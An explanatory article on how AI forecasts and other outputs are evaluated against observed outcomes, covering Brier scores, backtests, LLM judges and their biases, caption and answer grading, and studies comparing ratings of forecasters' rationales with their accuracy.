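# Evaluating AI Predictions Against Observed Outcomes

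## What does it mean to evaluate a prediction by its outcome?

Evaluating a prediction by its outcome means waiting until the predicted event has happened or failed to happen, then grading the prediction against the result. Meteorologists have long graded weather forecasts this way. Researchers now do the same with artificial intelligence, above all with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models predict political events, share prices and the course of patients' illnesses, usually with reasons. A reader has to decide how far to trust those reasons before the outcome is known.

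An example from finance shows the difficulty. In *Hindsight Preference Optimization for Financial Time Series Advisory*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same chart of Apple's daily share price and trading volume over 20 trading days, without the company's name or any dates, and asked each for advice about the next five. Two were large general-purpose models, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. The third was a much smaller model that Cui and colleagues had trained.

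All three forecasts described a strong rise in the price. Qwen's cited a breakout on day 11 and steady volume since, and gave a 55% probability to a further steady rise and 5% to a sell-off. Claude Sonnet's cited shrinking volume over the last few days as a possible sign that the rally was weakening, but took the quick recoveries after each dip to mean that buyers were still in control. It was also bullish, with a 10% probability of a sell-off. The small model's forecast treated the same shrinking volume as a sign of exhaustion, gave a 35% probability to a sell-off and was bearish. The share then fell 2.72%.

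It was impossible to tell from the three texts which one was right. A reader with the chart could have checked whether volume was shrinking, but not what that meant for the following week. Shrinking volume appeared in two of the models' texts as grounds for opposite conclusions, and a human analyst might have drawn either.

One case also proves nothing about skill. Cui and colleagues picked the example, and their own small model won. Their full test covered five large technology shares in 2017, with 235 periods in which the price moved by at least 1%. The small model's bearish calls were right 31.7% of the time. Prices fell in 31.9% of the periods, so random bearish calls would have been right about as often. Even in the Apple case, the small model underestimated the loss. The share was down 4.26% at its worst point, while the small model and Qwen had both expected a maximum loss of 2.5%.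 Claude Sonnet, which had the direction wrong, came closest with 3.5%.

### Terms

The three models were performing a predictive task, in which a model makes claims about something that is not yet determined or not yet observable at the time. For example, next week's share price is not yet determined, while last month's unemployment rate is determined but the public can't observe it until the statistics office publishes it. The outcome is what happened, recorded after the prediction.

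Resolution means declaring the outcome of a forecasting question under rules fixed in advance. The rules need care because a natural question often has no yes-or-no answer. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, an ongoing test of forecasting models that takes its questions from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a given thing happens. "Who will win the 2025-26 NBA Championship?" becomes a set of propositions, one for each team, and at most one can come true. A question about whom President Trump will officially meet in 2025 also becomes a set of propositions, but many of them can come true. On resolution, each proposition receives an outcome of 1 for yes or 0 for no.

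In the Apple example, the outcome had occurred years before the models wrote their advice. Researchers often test models on past events so that they don't have to wait for outcomes, and they call such a test a backtest. In *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026), each task has five parts: the text of the question, the earliest date at which anyone could sensibly forecast it, a simulated date at which the model must make its forecast, the resolution date, and the resolved outcome. The model can search only evidence timestamped before the simulated date. The task is still predictive because the model doesn't know the outcome, even if other people do. If the outcome appeared in the model's training data, the test is invalid, a problem known as leakage. *WorldReasoner* therefore drops a question for any model whose training data run past the date when the question opened.

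A rationale is the written reasoning that accompanies a forecast. Yang and colleagues collect a short rationale with every probability and keep it for later study, but they score models only on the probabilities.

An LLM judge is a large language model that researchers use to grade or rank the outputs of other models. The job can be almost clerical. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a judge decides whether a forecast matches the recorded answer, so a model that wrote "the FBI" gets credit when the recorded answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation". The same study also uses a judge to read the reasoning and report whether it cites a given piece of evidence and whether it accepts, weighs or rejects that evidence, a task that requires far more interpretation.

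The most common formula for scoring a probability is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and its outcome. The forecast is a probability between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25. Forecasters do best, on average, by stating the probability they believe.

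### The kinds of task concerned

Event forecasting is the best-studied case. The questions concern elections, wars, economic figures or sports results, and human forecasters with long records provide a standard of comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy. The comparison is inexact because the institute last collected superforecasters' own predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. A direct contest gave a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025,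 the professionals had led by 20 points on the same scale. All these figures come from scoring predictions against resolved questions, regardless of how well the forecasts were written.

Financial advice, as in the Apple example, mixes a forecast with reasoning, suggested actions and estimates of risk. The outcome provides different evidence about each. Later price movements can show that an expected loss was too small, but they cannot directly show that the stated reason for a fall was the real one.

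A medical prognosis can be checked against what happens to the patient. In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), Kuo, Chen and colleagues gave ChatGPT 18 clinical facts about each of 435 intensive-care patients with a brain haemorrhage, 86 of whom died in hospital, and asked for the probability that each patient would die there. ChatGPT ranked the patients by risk fairly well. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it usually assigned the higher risk to the one who died (about 87% of the time with the simplest prompt). But its probabilities were much too high. With the same prompt, it gave 44% of the survivors a risk of death above 50%. A conventional statistical model, trained on the outcomes of 1,016 other patients from the same hospitals, ranked the patients better and gave only about 5% of the survivors a risk above 50%. Comparing the predictions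 with the recorded deaths revealed this difference, and Kuo and colleagues caution that clinically coherent output need not match the patterns in real outcomes.

The newest of these tasks is predicting whether a research idea will work. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) collected 288 proposed changes to machine-learning programs and asked five LLMs how much each change would raise or lower the program's score. It then compared their predictions with the scores after training. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas, and the results explained about half of the variation in its predictions. All five models underestimated the size of the large score changes.

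The outcome here is a number produced at the end of a training run. For research ideas more broadly, someone has to decide what counts as an outcome. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) looks for papers resembling the idea that appeared in the following 30 months, and scores the idea by how often other researchers cited the best match and whether a leading conference accepted it. This measure is usable, but it gives even a good idea a zero if nobody happened to pursue it.

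### Three ways to evaluate

The oldest method is to show the prediction to a judge who does not know the outcome. The judge, a person or an LLM, usually rates the prediction on a scale. For comparison with the citation measure, Jiang had an LLM judge score each idea from 1 to 10 for novelty, feasibility, expected impact and overall quality. Medical studies often compare predictions with expert opinion instead. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health* describes several studies in which models read short case descriptions and predicted the long-term course of depression or schizophrenia, and researchers compared the answers with those of clinicians. Agreement shows that a model predicts as clinicians do, but not whether the clinicians are right, because the comparison does not include what later happened to any patient.

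A second method applies a formula to the forecast and the outcome. It needs no judge, except perhaps to match differently worded answers. Cui and colleagues did not score the Apple example this way, but it can illustrate the method. Qwen stated a confidence of 0.70 in its advice, Claude Sonnet 0.75 and the small model 0.65. If these figures are treated as probabilities that the outlook would prove right, the Brier scores are 0.49, 0.56 and 0.12. The small model, which was bearish, has the lowest and therefore best score, and Claude Sonnet scores worse than Qwen because it was more confident in the wrong answer. The formula ignores the rationale, so Claude Sonnet gets no credit for noticing the shrinking volume.

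The remaining method is to tell the judge the outcome and ask it to assess the whole text. Cui and colleagues gave an LLM judge the original chart with the next five days added, and had it rank competing pieces of advice by how well they had anticipated the move, including their reasoning and risk estimates. They then used the rankings to train their small model. The hope is that a judge who knows the outcome can tell sound analysis from a lucky guess. Chi and colleagues also worry that a model can reach the right answer for bad reasons, such as a remembered fact or an invented causal story. They combine two methods, using a formula to score the probability and a separate measure of how many of the events that proved important the model had identified in advance.

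Outcome-grounded evaluation is any method that uses the observed outcome to judge a prediction, whether through a formula or a judge who knows what happened. An LLM judge may appear under any of the three methods, so its evaluation is outcome-grounded only if it has the outcome.

### The argument for outcomes

The case for grading predictions by what later happened can be put in four steps.

1. The quality of a prediction depends, at least in part, on a fact that is missing when the model produces it. This is close to a matter of definition, given what a predictive task is.
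2. A judge without that fact can grade only features of the text, such as its coherence, its detail, its use of sources and its fit with what the judge already believes. This follows from the judge's position.
3. Those features may not track accuracy. This step is empirical. It could be true for one kind of task or judge and false for another.
4. So the verdict has to wait for the fact, or somebody has to validate the judge's grades against outcomes before relying on them. This follows from the other steps, provided that accuracy is what the user of the prediction wants.

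An 80% forecast can be sensible on the evidence even if the event doesn't happen, which limits what we can conclude from a single outcome. In that sense, the quality of the forecast may already be settled when the forecaster writes it down. But to call the 80% sensible is still to make a claim about the world. If the events a forecaster rates at 80% happen only half the time, the forecasts were worse than they looked, and we could learn this only from the outcomes.

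Besides grading the text of a prediction, a well-informed judge can make its own forecast and compare the two. This comparison may be useful if the judge forecasts well, but it only measures agreement with the judge's forecast, which was also made without knowing the outcome.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the empirical step, for which the evidence is mixed. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared readers' ratings of rationales with the accuracy of the forecasts they explained. In a large geopolitical tournament the correlation was 0.07, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In a later study with different questions and raters it was 0.19, still weak but clearly above zero.

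*TFRBench* (Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Models forecast series such as electricity use and share prices, and those whose reasoning scored higher with an LLM judge also made more accurate forecasts. However, the judge had reference reasoning from a process that checked candidate explanations by whether forecasts based on them came close to the true values. The judge's standard therefore already depended on the outcomes, so the result is little evidence of how well a judge with only the text would do.

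Validating a judge instead of waiting for outcomes also requires an empirical assumption, that grades which tracked accuracy on old questions will keep tracking it on new ones. The two correlations from Karvetski and colleagues are a reason for caution about this assumption. Raters in the tournament scored rationales against a checklist of good forecasting practice, while raters in the later study scored how helpful they found them, and the correlation with accuracy more than doubled. The questions and the measure of accuracy also changed, so the checklist may not explain the difference. Still, validating one set of ratings would have given a poor idea of how well the other tracked accuracy.

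## Why can captions and answers be graded at once when forecasts cannot?

A grader can check a caption or an answer on the day a model writes it, because everything that decides its quality already exists. Cui and colleagues draw this contrast when they explain why their financial model needed a new kind of training. People can judge an image caption immediately, but not advice about next week's share price. Listing what the quality of each output depends on makes the contrast exact:

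- The quality of a caption depends on the image and the text.
- The quality of an answer depends on the question, the text and an existing fact.
- The quality of a forecast depends on the input, the text and an outcome.

Whether an answer or a forecast is correct depends on something outside the input. The question "When did Brazil become a republic?" doesn't contain the year 1889, but the year is fixed and a grader can look it up. Nobody can look up the outcome of a forecast when the model writes it, and the input doesn't determine that outcome. The same 20-day share chart could come before a rise or a fall, so the same advice could turn out good or bad.

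Some forecasts can be graded before the outcome is known. A forecast of 50% for heads on a fair coin can be marked correct before the toss, because the grader knows the true probability. Nobody knows the true probability for an election or a share price, so the grader has to make a separate forecast for comparison or wait for the outcome.

### Grading captions

The oldest automatic method compares a caption with one or more reference captions that people wrote for the same image. The best-known measures are BLEU (2002), CIDEr (2015) and SPICE (2016). BLEU was meant for machine translation. *VELA* (2025), a paper on grading long captions, still lists all three as standard but argues that they suit only short captions.

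BLEU counts how many of a caption's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference, and lowers the score if the caption is too short. *Empowering World Models with Reflection for Embodied Video Prediction* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this goes wrong. The reference was "Cut out the tomato stem with a knife on the cutting board", and a model wrote "Chop the tomato with a knife on the cutting board". Nine of the model's ten words occur in the reference, as do seven of its nine two-word sequences. The BLEU score is therefore high, although the two sentences describe different actions.

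CIDEr also compares word sequences, but gives more weight to those that are rare across the collection, so "tomato stem" counts for more than "on the". SPICE converts each caption into a graph of objects, attributes and relations, and compares the graphs.

All three measures depend on what the reference writer chose to mention. *A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat on a table with a football. One person might mention the cat's yellow eyes and the open book nearby, and another that the cat is to the left of the ball. Either caption would score poorly against the other. The human captions in COCO, a widely used collection, are also short, so a longer caption can lose points for correct details that the human left out.

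Newer methods use the image. CLIPScore, from 2021, measures how similar the caption is to the image, using a model that represents images and texts in the same form. Other researchers give the image and the caption to a multimodal model, a language model that also accepts images, and ask it for a score. Such judges are common in 2025 and 2026, but researchers still use the older measures. Chi, Fan and colleagues report BLEU, CIDEr and SPICE alongside scores from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

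Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VCap*, combine a reference with a judge that sees the image. They use the resulting scores to train a captioning model, and the reference may itself contain mistakes. The judge works in three steps:

1. It lists the facts that the reference mentions and the new caption omits, and the points on which the two disagree.
2. It checks each of these against the image, and drops the complaint if the image doesn't support the reference.
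3. It gives scores from 0 to 10 for correctness, completeness and quality of writing.

These scores matched people's preferences between pairs of captions 61.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a modest result, given that the judge has all the evidence when grading a caption.

One limitation is that the judge looks for contradictions only where the reference mentions something. Lu and colleagues analyse this with a simplified model. Suppose an image contains N facts, the reference covers m of them, and each error in the new caption concerns a different fact, chosen at random. The chance that the judge misses all of e errors is then

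(N − m)/N × (N − m − 1)/(N − 1) × …, with e factors in total.

If a reference covers five of 20 facts, a single error goes undetected 75% of the time, and two errors both go undetected about 55% of the time. Real errors aren't random, so these figures are only illustrative. Lu and colleagues argue that gaps in the reference matter less for training. Every additional error lowers the chance that no error is detected, however short the reference, so the model still learns to make fewer errors.

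Tang and colleagues score captions without references. An image generator draws a new picture from the caption alone, and a vision model then answers questions about that picture. If the caption left out the football, the vision model will probably get questions about the ball wrong. Averaged over ten sets of visual tasks, performance was 52.3% with the original images, 43.7% with pictures drawn from the best model's captions, and 20.8% with pictures drawn from an early captioning system's captions. The score also depends on how well the generator draws, and Tang and colleagues have not checked it against human judgments of the captions. *ITIScore* (2026) also redraws the image, but then feeds the original, the new picture and the caption to a model that predicts a rating for each aspect of quality.

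### Grading answers

The simplest way to grade a short answer is exact match, in which a program compares the answer with a key after removing differences such as capitalization. A related measure, token F1, gives partial credit for shared words. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that both miss many correct answers from language models because the models often phrase them differently from the key.

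Researchers now commonly give an LLM judge the question, the answer key and the answer to be graded, and ask whether the answer matches the key. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes a version in which the judge compares the two texts twice, swapping their order because judges sometimes favour whichever comes first. Each time, the judge gives 0 for no match, 2 for a partial match or 4 for a full match. The program divides both scores by 4 and averages them, so one full and one partial match give 0.75.

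Some graders also distinguish a wrong answer from an admission of ignorance. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. The model's evaluation score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. On one set of factual questions, it got 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong, for a score of 37.2.

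A judge with an answer key can be extremely accurate if the answers are simple. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a test built on South Korea's university entrance examination, used GPT-5 as its judge. A program could also grade the 227 questions whose correct answers were whole numbers. It extracted a final answer from 70,431 of 95,072 responses, and its grades matched the judge's on 99.31% of those. It found no final answer in the other quarter, which shows why the researchers wanted a judge.

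### Immediate grades can still be wrong

LLM judges do worse on longer answers, and their errors don't always go in the same direction. *BLUEX v2* (2026) covers open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. Two people and an LLM judge marked the same answers against a list of criteria. The two people agreed with each other on 94.5% of the marks, while the judge agreed with one of them on 89.5% and the other on 87.0%. Most of the judge's errors were marks that were too generous.

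In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests models on questions about statutes, the judge was too strict. It agreed with human graders on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers, rejected 10.8% that the humans accepted, and accepted 0.9% that they rejected. Some of the rejected answers were correct but less specific than the answer key. GPT-4o scored 62.1% by the judge's grades and 72.0% by the human grades.

The choice of judge can also change a ranking. Wei and colleagues had three judges grade the same answers. Their own model came first under all three, with scores between 35.6 and 39.7, but two weaker models changed places. The original model scored 5.3 and a conventionally fine-tuned version 1.4 under one judge, while under another they scored 6.5 and 6.7.

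Wording alone can affect a grade. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with 96 answers to questions about images, adding phrases that contained no information about the image, such as "The image captures this moment with clarity, allowing for a detailed observation." The padding changed none of the factual claims, but three recent judges (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5) all gave the padded answers higher scores and reported fewer invented details in them.

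Length causes a similar problem for captions. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which longer captions contained more invented details, and others in which multimodal judges preferred longer texts. A judge with that preference may reward the captions most likely to contain errors.

Judges also tend to favour their own captions. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models caption 4,500 images each. Every model then scored all 54,000 captions, once with human references and once without. A model might score its own captions highly because they are good, so Koyama and colleagues adjusted for how high each judge's scores generally were and how well each model's captions scored with all the judges. After this adjustment, all 12 models still favoured their own captions, even with the human references.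 Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave its own captions an average of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-4o gave the same captions 0.69. The 12 models are no longer current, so the size of the effect may be different today.

A second grader can find these errors by going back to the image or the source, but can't find errors in judging forecasts that way. In the statute test, two of the researchers, neither with specialist legal training, graded the answers. They could do so because they had the official answer and the relevant legal documents for every question. Their grades agreed closely.

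*A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) uses the same advantage to test judges that are supposed to look at images. The researchers replace one correct detail in a piece of reasoning about an image, such as a colour or a number of objects, with a plausible false one. They keep the rest of the text consistent, so a judge can find the error only by checking the image. They also edit the image to make the false detail true. A judge that relies on the image should then change its verdict.

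Nobody can build this test today from a forecast of next week's share price, because nobody knows yet which figures are false. If style sways a judge's grades of forecasts, the errors will go uncorrected until the outcome is known.

### Predicting a frame that already exists

Showing a model the start of a recorded video and asking what happens next falls between answering and forecasting. Researchers can grade the prediction at once because the rest of the video already exists. As in forecasting, though, the model can't see the outcome, and the earlier frames don't fully determine it.

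*Prediction and Description of Near-Future Activities in Video* (Mahmud, Billah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from cooking videos. Two cooks each washed, peeled and sliced something. One then opened a spice container and added spice, while the other put the food in a bowl, puréed it and smelled it. A model given only the first three actions could not have predicted which would follow. A bowl in view made the purée more likely, so looking more closely at the scene removed some of the uncertainty, though not necessarily all.

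A sensible prediction can get a low score if the grader compares it only with what happened. In *A-CAP*, Vo, Luong and colleagues (2023) gave their model the first four photos of a five-photo series and had it caption the unseen fifth. For one wedding series, the model predicted the cutting of the cake, but the fifth photo showed a night scene and the caption scored badly. Vo and colleagues consider the prediction reasonable and acknowledge that their measures don't allow for more than one possible future.

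They also report that their model's lead over its rivals grows if they exclude such cases. Excluding series because the fifth photo was surprising is risky, because it removes exactly the cases in which confident predictions fail and leaves a test of how well a model predicts typical events.

Another of their results suggests that the scores measured more than foresight. One rival system could see the fifth photo, yet it scored lower than A-CAP on all nine measures. A-CAP may have been better at writing the kind of caption that people write for photo albums.

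Chi, Fan and colleagues had trouble scoring responses to EVA-Bench, a set of 125 video samples. Some of its tasks ask what a person or robot will do next, and others ask for a description of an action in view. When GPT-4o graded the responses with instructions from an earlier test, it gave "many reasonable predictions" a score of 0. Chi, Fan and colleagues attribute the zeros to the complexity of the tasks, but it's unclear how many went to plausible next steps that didn't happen.

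To solve this, they had GPT-4o grade the object, the type of action, the location and the attributes separately, with 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. A nearly correct response now gets partial credit. But responses are still compared with the one recorded step, so if a cook could equally well have rinsed the knife or wiped the board, a reasonable prediction can still lose credit. The grading is also strict about wording. In one of their examples, "get the fork" earns only half credit for the type of action when the reference is "pick up the fork".

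Driving provides a more controlled test. In *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs*, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models five seconds of video from a car and asked multiple-choice questions about what the scene would look like up to 12 seconds later. A model got credit only if it chose the right option in each of several runs, with the options reordered each time. Chang and colleagues also asked the questions with the relevant frame in view, which shows how many errors come from misreading images rather than poor prediction.

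| Model | Frame in view | 1 second ahead | 4 seconds ahead | 12 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.1% | 59.1% | 41.1% | 31.6% |
| LLaVA-Video | 58.1% | 53.7% | 46.5% | 43.4% |

GPT-4o was better at reading the frame, but LLaVA-Video, a model that takes video as input, was better at predicting the scene four or more seconds ahead. Some of GPT-4o's decline must be due to traffic being unpredictable, since no model can know whether a car out of view is about to turn. But LLaVA-Video had the same five seconds of video and did 11.8 points better at predicting 12 seconds ahead, so at least that much of GPT-4o's shortfall was avoidable. How much better an ideal forecaster would have done is unknown.

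Chang and colleagues also had models describe the future scene in their own words. For one comparison, the reference was the same model's description of the real future frame. This means nobody has to write references, but if the model overlooks a cyclist in the real frame, the reference will omit the cyclist.

These tests separate two difficulties of live forecasting, which are that the grader has to wait and that the input leaves more than one outcome possible. Recorded video, like any backtest, removes the wait, but the input still allows several outcomes. An unpublished unemployment figure has only one possible answer, but the grader has to wait for it. Testing models on past events therefore saves time but doesn't make a single outcome a fairer standard.

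### Checkable now, later or never

A single text can contain claims that a grader can check at different times. The advice about Apple's shares combined a description of past trading volume, a prediction for the next five days and an explanation that even the later prices could not confirm. It therefore makes sense to sort the claims as well as the tasks. Some forecasts never resolve, for example because nobody carries out the plan they were about.

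| When | Example | What settles it | Suitable evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | A caption for a photo | The photo | A judge that sees the photo, with people checking a sample of its grades |
| Now | An answer to an exam question | The key or a reliable source | Exact match for numbers; an LLM judge with the key for longer answers |
| Now, for the grader only | What happens next in a recorded video | The hidden frames | Probabilities for several possible futures, scored over many videos |
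| Later | Whether a share will fall next week | The share price | The Brier score over many forecasts, compared with the score of a simple forecast such as the historical average |
| Later | A patient's risk of dying in hospital | The hospital's records | Comparison of the stated risks with death rates among many patients |
| Never | How one patient would have done on a treatment they didn't receive | Nothing observable | A randomised trial to estimate the average effect; expert review of the reasoning for the individual |
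| Never | Whether a research idea that nobody tries would have worked | Nothing observable | Expert review, reported as opinion and not as accuracy |

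## Do judges who cannot see the outcome reward plausible reasoning?

Judges who cannot see the outcome do reward plausible reasoning, up to a point. In a large study of a forecasting tournament, human readers rated longer explanations much higher, although the accompanying forecasts were no more accurate. But a person's average rating over ten or more explanations gave a fair idea of how good a forecaster they were.

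### Explanations and accuracy in a forecasting tournament

Karvetski and colleagues analysed a geopolitical tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Participants gave probabilities for events and could add an explanation. The study used each person's first explanation on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words. That left 55,463 forecasts with explanations, on 368 questions.

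To measure accuracy, Karvetski and colleagues compared each forecaster's Brier score with the crowd's, taking the median of the previous 11 forecasts by other people as the crowd:

Accuracy = crowd's Brier score − forecaster's Brier score

Suppose the crowd gives an event a 60% chance, a forecaster gives it 80%, and it happens. The crowd scores 0.16 and the forecaster 0.04, and the difference, 0.12, is the forecaster's accuracy. Comparing forecasters with the crowd keeps them from looking accurate just because they answered easy questions. For people who explained at least ten forecasts in a season, the study also averaged a similar measure over the whole season, which gave 1,770 season records.

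GPT-4o then looked for sixty reasoning patterns in each rationale. Some were good practice, such as using statistics from past cases, and others were faults, such as oversimplifying or relying on gut feeling. It scored each pattern 0 if absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present. In one example from December 2013, a forecaster gave a 2% chance that six-party talks with North Korea would resume before the new year, reasoning that time was short and that North Korea had shown no willingness to discuss its nuclear weapons. GPT-4o received the question, the resolution rules, the probability and the rationale, but not the outcome.

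Karvetski and colleagues combined the sixty scores into one grade using LASSO, a form of regression that gives many of them no weight. They fitted the weights to the accuracy of other forecasts. The grade had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and 0.51 with the accuracy of forecasters over a season. Older methods of text analysis, which count features such as emotional words, reached correlations of 0.06 and 0.39.

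GPT-4o wasn't told how a forecast had turned out, but the outcomes of other forecasts determined which patterns counted, so its grade wasn't fully independent of outcomes. The result shows that explanations contain information about accuracy, though an ordinary reader may not find it.

A correlation of 0.19 is also less weak than it looks, because chance limits how strongly anything can correlate with the accuracy of single forecasts. Even a sensible forecast scores badly when the less likely outcome occurs. Averaging over a season removes much of this noise. In a separate analysis of consecutive seasons, forecasters' accuracy in one season had a correlation of 0.70 with their accuracy in the next, but only 0.13 with the accuracy of single forecasts. The grade based on reasoning patterns did slightly better on single forecasts, with a correlation of 0.16.

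### What human readers rewarded

In the tournament's last season, other forecasters used a checklist of good practice to rate the usefulness of selected rationales from 1 to 5. The raters had forecast the same questions, and they saw each rationale but not the probability that went with it. Karvetski and colleagues used the 5,190 rationales with at least three ratings, and later repeated the comparison on 42,809 rationales from a separate forecasting study.

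| Correlation with | Tournament: human ratings | Tournament: LLM-scored patterns | Later study: human ratings | Later study: LLM-scored patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of single forecasts | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy of forecasters | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

In the tournament, human ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the length of the rationale, measured as the square root of the word count. Readers were therefore rewarding length, even though it had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.03).

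Readers mostly recognized which features were good or bad signs, but they misjudged how much each should count. They gave higher ratings to facts, concrete reasoning and attention to timing, and lower ones to gut feeling, oversimplification and one-sided evidence. Karvetski and colleagues estimated each feature's weight in predicting the ratings and in predicting accuracy, with the other features held fixed. The correlation between the two sets of weights was only 0.06. Length had the largest weight for the ratings but a small negative one for accuracy. Extreme confidence, such as writing that an event "will" happen, was the strongest sign of an inaccurate forecast, but readers almost ignored it.

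The gap between 0.07 and 0.23 is not a fair comparison of people and GPT-4o, however. Only GPT-4o was given the forecasts, and the same explanation might accompany a forecast of 60% or 95%. The largest positive weight in its grade went to whether the forecast matched the explanation, which the human readers couldn't check. They also had no outcomes from earlier seasons from which to learn what to look for. And because GPT-4o was trained long after the tournament, it may have drawn on training data about some of the events.

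Noise in the outcomes can't explain the gap, because it affects both measures on the same forecasts. Noise in the ratings may explain part of it, since two readers' ratings of the same rationales had an average correlation of only 0.33. But it can't be the main reason the ratings followed accuracy so poorly, because the averaged ratings were reliable enough to follow length closely.

In the later study, human ratings tracked the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the LLM-scored patterns, which were built for that purpose. The questions were settled in summer 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended, so it could not have memorized the answers. Readers rated helpfulness this time, and their ratings again favored longer rationales, with a correlation of 0.53. Readers' ratings can therefore provide some information about accuracy even when they favor length.

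The later study had only 24 questions, though. All the forecasts on a question depend on the same outcome, so the 42,809 rationales provide far fewer than 42,809 independent tests. The difference between 0.19 and 0.16 might well reverse with other questions. The tournament ratings covered more questions, but still only 87.

### Choosing the best of 16 explanations

People often use ratings to choose. Suppose someone collects 16 forecasts with explanations and keeps the one with the highest rating. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying this by a correlation gives the expected gain in the other quantity, assuming a straight-line relation. With the tournament's correlations:

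Gain in accuracy = 1.77 × 0.07 ≈ 0.12 standard deviations

Gain in length = 1.77 × 0.62 ≈ 1.10 standard deviations

The chosen explanation is much longer than average, but its forecast is barely more accurate. With the later study's correlations, the gains are 0.34 in accuracy and 0.94 in length.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the readers. A word count is exact, while the score of a single forecast is mostly luck, so 0.12 standard deviations of that score may correspond to a larger improvement in the forecast itself. Even so, the selection would mainly increase length.

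The straight-line assumption is more doubtful, and its error goes in the opposite direction. When Karvetski and colleagues sorted the tournament rationales into nine equal groups by human rating, average accuracy rose from −0.10 in the lowest group to −0.05 in the third. Within the middle and top thirds, higher ratings brought no significant gain in accuracy, so the ratings could be used to identify poor forecasts but not to separate good ones from average ones.

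This limits how many candidates are worth collecting. With four candidates, the chance that all of them come from the bottom third is only 1 in 81, so choosing the best of four already avoids most of the poor forecasts. Going from four to 16 would add little accuracy but would raise the expected gain in length from 0.64 to 1.10 standard deviations. The LLM-scored patterns had a similar weakness, since most of their accuracy gain on single forecasts also came in the bottom third.

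### Why detail is convincing

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a likely mechanism in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In July 1982, they gave a question to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension.

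An invasion and a suspension of relations together can't be more probable than a suspension alone, because every case of both is also a case of suspension. Yet the average estimate was 0.47% for the combination and 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy.

Each analyst saw only one version, like a judge who rates a single rationale. If a forecast depends on a five-step story, and each step is 80% likely given the previous ones, the whole story has only a 33% chance of happening. But each added step can make the story read better. Forecasters also usually explain their forecasts with such stories. GPT-4o labeled 77% of the tournament rationales as using causal reasoning and 19% as using statistical reasoning.

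Detail in a rationale can be evidence, such as a report that troops have already moved to a border, which can rightly raise the probability of an invasion. It can also add conditions that must all be met, such as a prediction that the troops will move next week, after the government falls. Both kinds make a rationale longer and more specific, so a reader who rewards detail in general will reward both. This may be part of why tournament readers liked long explanations, but the correlations can't show whether it is.

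The psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer later objected that many people in such experiments take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", which would make their answers less irrational. The objection is weaker for professional forecasters who had to give a percentage. Even if the objection holds, a judge who grades plausibility when asked about probability will reward the wrong forecasts.

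### How LLM judges rate the reasoning of other models

Prophet Arena lets researchers compare ratings of language models' reasoning with the accuracy of the models' forecasts. Each day, Yang and colleagues add 20 events from Kalshi, a US prediction market. A search program based on GPT-4o looks for ten recent sources on each event. Every model receives the same sources and market prices, so differences between forecasts come from how the models use the information. Each model forecasts several times as the event approaches. The main results cover 23 models and 1,367 events, 76% of them in sports. They exclude forecasts made less than three hours before resolution, when the latest news matters more than reasoning. Prophet Arena also measures calibration and betting returns.

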